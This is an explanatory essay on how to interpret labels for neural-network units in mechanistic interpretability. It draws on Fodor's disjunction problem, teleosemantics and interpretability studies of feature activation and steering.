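*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies a distinction from the philosophy of mind to neural networks. A representation has a *vehicle*, the internal signal, and a *content*, the outside condition that the signal represents. A unit is a possible vehicle, and a label is a claim about its content. Philosophers have struggled for decades to explain why a vehicle has one content rather than another.

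The simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it cannot account for mistakes, as Jerry Fodor pointed out in the 1980s. Suppose a state in someone's mind usually occurs when they see a horse, and occasionally when they see a cow on a dark night. On this theory the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person who sees the cow has not mistaken it for a horse. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation, including one for machine learning, has to deal with it.

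Fred Dretske's version concerns marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides them down toward the oxygen-free water they need to survive. The magnets could stand for magnetic north or for oxygen-free water. If a researcher holds a bar magnet nearby and a bacterium swims up into water that kills it, its magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is but correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacterium's behavior is the same under both descriptions.

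Dretske earlier suggested that a state's content is fixed during a learning period, when a teacher corrects mistakes, and that it is an error if anything else triggers the state afterwards. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would have triggered the state during the learning period too, if one had come along. This objection applies almost literally to neural networks, which have a training period with a known set of examples. If those examples included no dark cows, training never corrected the network for treating dark cows as horses.

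A labeler's matching rule doesn't solve the problem either. A unit might fire on all 100 horses in a probing dataset and on 5 of the 100 cows, the ones in dark photographs. The table gives the IoU for three labels.

| Label | IoU |
|---|---|
| horse | 100/105 = 0.95 |
| horse or cow | 105/200 = 0.53 |
| horse or dark cow | 105/105 = 1.00 |

If a unit fires on horses and on five dark cows, the best-scoring label is "horse" when the vocabulary contains only single words, and "horse or dark cow" when it allows OR and has a term for dark cows. A score that measures fit is lower for "horse" because that label leaves out the cows, but the score doesn't show whether firing on a dark cow is a mistake. More images wouldn't settle this, because both labels would keep scoring as they do now, and the activations record only that the unit fired, not whether it should have.

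Researchers face this choice in practice whenever a unit is also active on things outside its label. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often this happens in a scene classifier. They labeled 64 neurons with classes from a Wikipedia-based collection of about 2 million. Neuron 43 got the label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a divided road. It was active on 96 percent of the images that Google returned for that term. It was also active on many images without a central reservation:

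| Neuron 43's activation, relative to its maximum | Other Google images | ADE20K images without a central reservation |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 85% | 45% |
| above 20% | 58% | 34% |
| above 40% | 20% | 15% |
| above 60% | 3% | 4% |

Dalal and colleagues treat the off-label activity as the label's margin of error. But if a central reservation appears in 1 image in 100, a nonzero activation raises the chance that one is present only to about 1.1 percent (using the Google figures). "Central reservation, with errors" is then an odd description, because the neuron is active on nearly everything. "Central reservation or any of many other things" fits the weak activations better, and "central reservation" may fit the strongest ones. Whether the other images look like errors or like part of the content therefore depends partly on the activation threshold.

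The margins of Dalal and colleagues also don't account for how rare a concept is, and neither did the balanced accuracy of the "airplane" unit. A neuron labeled "buffet" activates above 20 percent of its maximum on 12.4 percent of the images without a buffet, and they infer that at most about 12.4 percent of its detections are wrong. But if 1 image in 100 shows a buffet, more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

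### Function as a way out

Many philosophers answer the disjunction problem by tying content to function, an approach called *teleosemantics*. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) names two requirements. The mechanism that produces a state must have the right kind of selection history, and something downstream must use the state in the right way. If evolution favored the state because it helped animals deal with horses, then it means "horse", and it is an error when a dark cow triggers it.

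Training gives a network something like a history of selection, since it adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. This makes an output unit's function clear. Training rewarded the "horse" unit for firing on pictures with that label, so firing on a cow is a mistake. Nobody assigned a hidden unit a label during training, so its function has to come from what it contributes to the network's answers.

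According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Fodor complained in 1990 that functions leave content indeterminate too. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at other small dark specks. If nearly all such specks near the frog are flies, selection for catching flies is also selection for snapping at specks, and evolution gives no reason to prefer either description. Network Dissection's "crosswalk" unit, which a person had labeled "horizontal lines", raises the same question. If most strong horizontal stripes in the training photographs were crosswalks, training would have rewarded a detector for either about equally. Researchers, unlike evolutionary biologists, can change the training set and retrain, but this produces another network, whose unit may have a different function.

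Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance, is also a problem for theories that base content on history. It behaves as the person does, but classical teleosemantics implies that its states have no content because it has no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would not have settled content at first. Networks with random weights raise the same problem in a less exotic form. The SAE feature that fired on the word "papers" in an untrained transformer has no useful training behind it, so on a history-based theory the label "papers" accurately predicts its activity without giving its content.

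### Four readings of a label

A researcher who labels a unit "horse" could mean four things, which differ in what they imply when the unit fires on a dark cow.

| "Horse" is | What it claims | What firing on a dark cow shows |
|---|---|---|
| a report, limited by the instrument's resolution | the unit represents horses, as far as this method can determine | an error by the unit, or a detail that the method is too coarse to include |
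| true relative to a vocabulary | "horse" fits better than the other available words | nothing, unless the vocabulary has a term for dark cows |
| a prediction | the unit will fire on horses and on little else | a wrong prediction |
| a claim about causal role | the network uses the unit to deal with horses | an error if the network goes on to treat the cow as a horse |

### A report with limited resolution

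On this reading, the unit has a definite content, which a labeler describes more or less precisely. The best evidence comes from cases where finer tools add detail without contradicting the coarser ones. Rao and colleagues' two features labeled "bridge" were relabeled "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" when the word list grew, and the original label was correct for both. Similarly, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that a single "scientist" feature can split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a wider SAE.

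Greenspan and colleagues use ideas from physics to describe a good resolution. They distinguish an *implicit cutoff*, the finest structure the network has learned to distinguish, from an *explicit cutoff*, which the researcher sets through choices such as the number of SAE features. A good explicit cutoff matches the implicit one, although a researcher may choose a coarser description on purpose. If researchers could measure the implicit cutoff, they could tell when a label is too coarse for the network and when it adds distinctions the network doesn't make.

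Changing the vocabulary sometimes changes what a label claims, not just how precise it is. When Rao and colleagues deleted the word "bridge", the features' labels became "prague" and "lisbon", and no increase in resolution leads from "lisbon" to "suspension bridge". A wider SAE also replaces the units themselves, so the Einstein feature is a new unit rather than a more precise version of the old one. Greenspan and colleagues only conjecture that networks have a hierarchy of features along some natural scale, and they don't expect a single correct way to describe it. If there are several natural scales, two labels could both be correct at full resolution and still imply different numbers of concepts for the same unit.

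### True relative to a vocabulary

If a label only means that a word fits best among those available, the conflicts disappear. "Pool-table" and "horse" are both correct for neuron 239, each for its own set of images and concepts. "Polysemantic" and "monosemantic" are also both correct in the example with cats and dogs, where only the list of words changed. This reading accurately describes what a labeler's formula computes.

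There is a parallel in neuroscience, where researchers who record from the prefrontal cortex often say that a neuron has *mixed selectivity*, meaning that its firing depends on a combination of task variables, which the experimenter chooses when designing the task. Suppose a monkey sees a light on the left or the right, then has to look left or right, and a neuron fires whenever the two sides match. The neuron is mixed with respect to the side of the light and the side of the response, because neither variable alone predicts its firing. If the experimenter had instead labeled each trial "same side" or "opposite side", the neuron would be selective for one variable, even though the recordings would be the same.

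But this reading makes some misleading labels true. If a vocabulary consists of medical findings, "lung opacity" could be the best available label for the neuron that responds to one hospital's X-ray markings. The label would then be correct even if it badly misled a doctor. The reading also makes it hard to say what researchers learn when they change the network and keep the vocabulary, as in the rotation experiment, where the number of matches to the same dictionary fell sharply. Such results concern the network as well as the words. A label depends on a vocabulary, but the inputs that activate a unit don't, and those inputs can make one vocabulary better than another for describing the unit.

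### A prediction about activations

If a label is a hypothesis about when the unit fires, labels from different vocabularies can be tested against each other. For example, we can decide between "pets" and "cats or dogs" by checking whether the unit fires on a picture of a rabbit. This reading also matches how researchers score explanations of language-model features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that some researchers at Anthropic say automatic descriptions should count only as hypotheses about the concepts behind a feature.

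The claims that people base on these scores usually go further. Zhang and Wang say that the scoring aims to measure whether a feature responds to a single coherent concept. A prediction task doesn't measure that, since a label such as "cats and suspension bridges" can predict a unit's activity perfectly. The most accurate prediction always includes the dark cows, so someone who applied this reading strictly would never conclude that a unit misfires, only that its description is incomplete. In practice, an explainer limited to a few words will write "horse", which in effect treats the cows as errors, but only because there is no room to mention them.

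Researchers can use labels for many purposes without a theory of content, such as predicting which documents will activate a feature. But predicting activations isn't enough to support a claim like "the model is thinking about horses". For that, the unit must also affect what the model does.

### A claim about causal role

On Freiesleben's account, learning a concept means being able to tell what it applies to and to use it in tasks. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do ordinary sums without it. Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't have. He concludes that the evidence is against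 single units representing concepts, because units often only weakly coactivate with a concept and don't share its functional role.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes *information*, what a state correlates with, from *use*, what changes in the system when someone alters the state. Nearly all the labelers in the earlier cases measure only information. Testing use requires an intervention. In an example that Ronge and colleagues retell, Templeton and colleagues set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk".

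Pach and colleagues measured such effects for many units. They inserted SAE features into the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave it a blank white image and asked for a one-word description. They turned up 1,000 features one at a time and used CLIP to compare each answer with the feature's top images. The similarity averaged 0.259, against 0.212 without the intervention. Randomly paired images and class names average 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between a random and a correct match. The top images, which show what activates a feature, therefore also indicate what it does to the output.

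Ronge and colleagues tested whether this link is reliable. They adopted Freiesleben's two conditions as a working definition and tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic findings, extracting features and steering the model with them, but the effects were fragile and depended on the layer, the context and how strongly they amplified a feature. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. They point out that automatic labels are based entirely on what activates a feature, so the label and the effect of steering are separate pieces of evidence that can conflict.

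One paper's title refers to a coffee feature that activates on coffins. This is the disjunction problem in a real model. The feature might represent coffee and misfire on "coffins", it might represent both words, or it might respond to the letters they share. A list of its activations is compatible with all three. Turning the feature up provides new evidence, because writing about both funerals and espresso would suggest a different content from writing only about espresso. However, this often forces the feature far above its normal range, where the model may behave in ways it never does on ordinary text. A fairer test would be to switch the feature off in sentences about coffins and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

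Intervening on a unit can also lead to a label that conflicts with the one based on its activations. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods but may be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter. Its label depends on whether we describe the information it carries or how the network uses it. Freiesleben requires the same concept to pass both tests, so on his definition the neuron might represent neither periods nor capitalization. This requirement is strict, but it avoids calling a unit a "period detector" when the rest of the network uses it for something else.

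Causal evidence can settle some cases of error, but only with a standard of correctness from outside the unit. Suppose the horse unit fires on a dark cow and the classifier answers "horse". If switching the unit off changes the answer to "cow", the unit caused a mistake, and it makes sense to say that it represented the cow as a horse. The answer is a mistake because people labeled the photograph "cow" and wanted the network to agree. Researchers can record which inputs activate a unit, and what happens when they change its activation, without naming any concepts. To call some of those activations errors, they need a task, and people define an image classifier's task with a list of class names.
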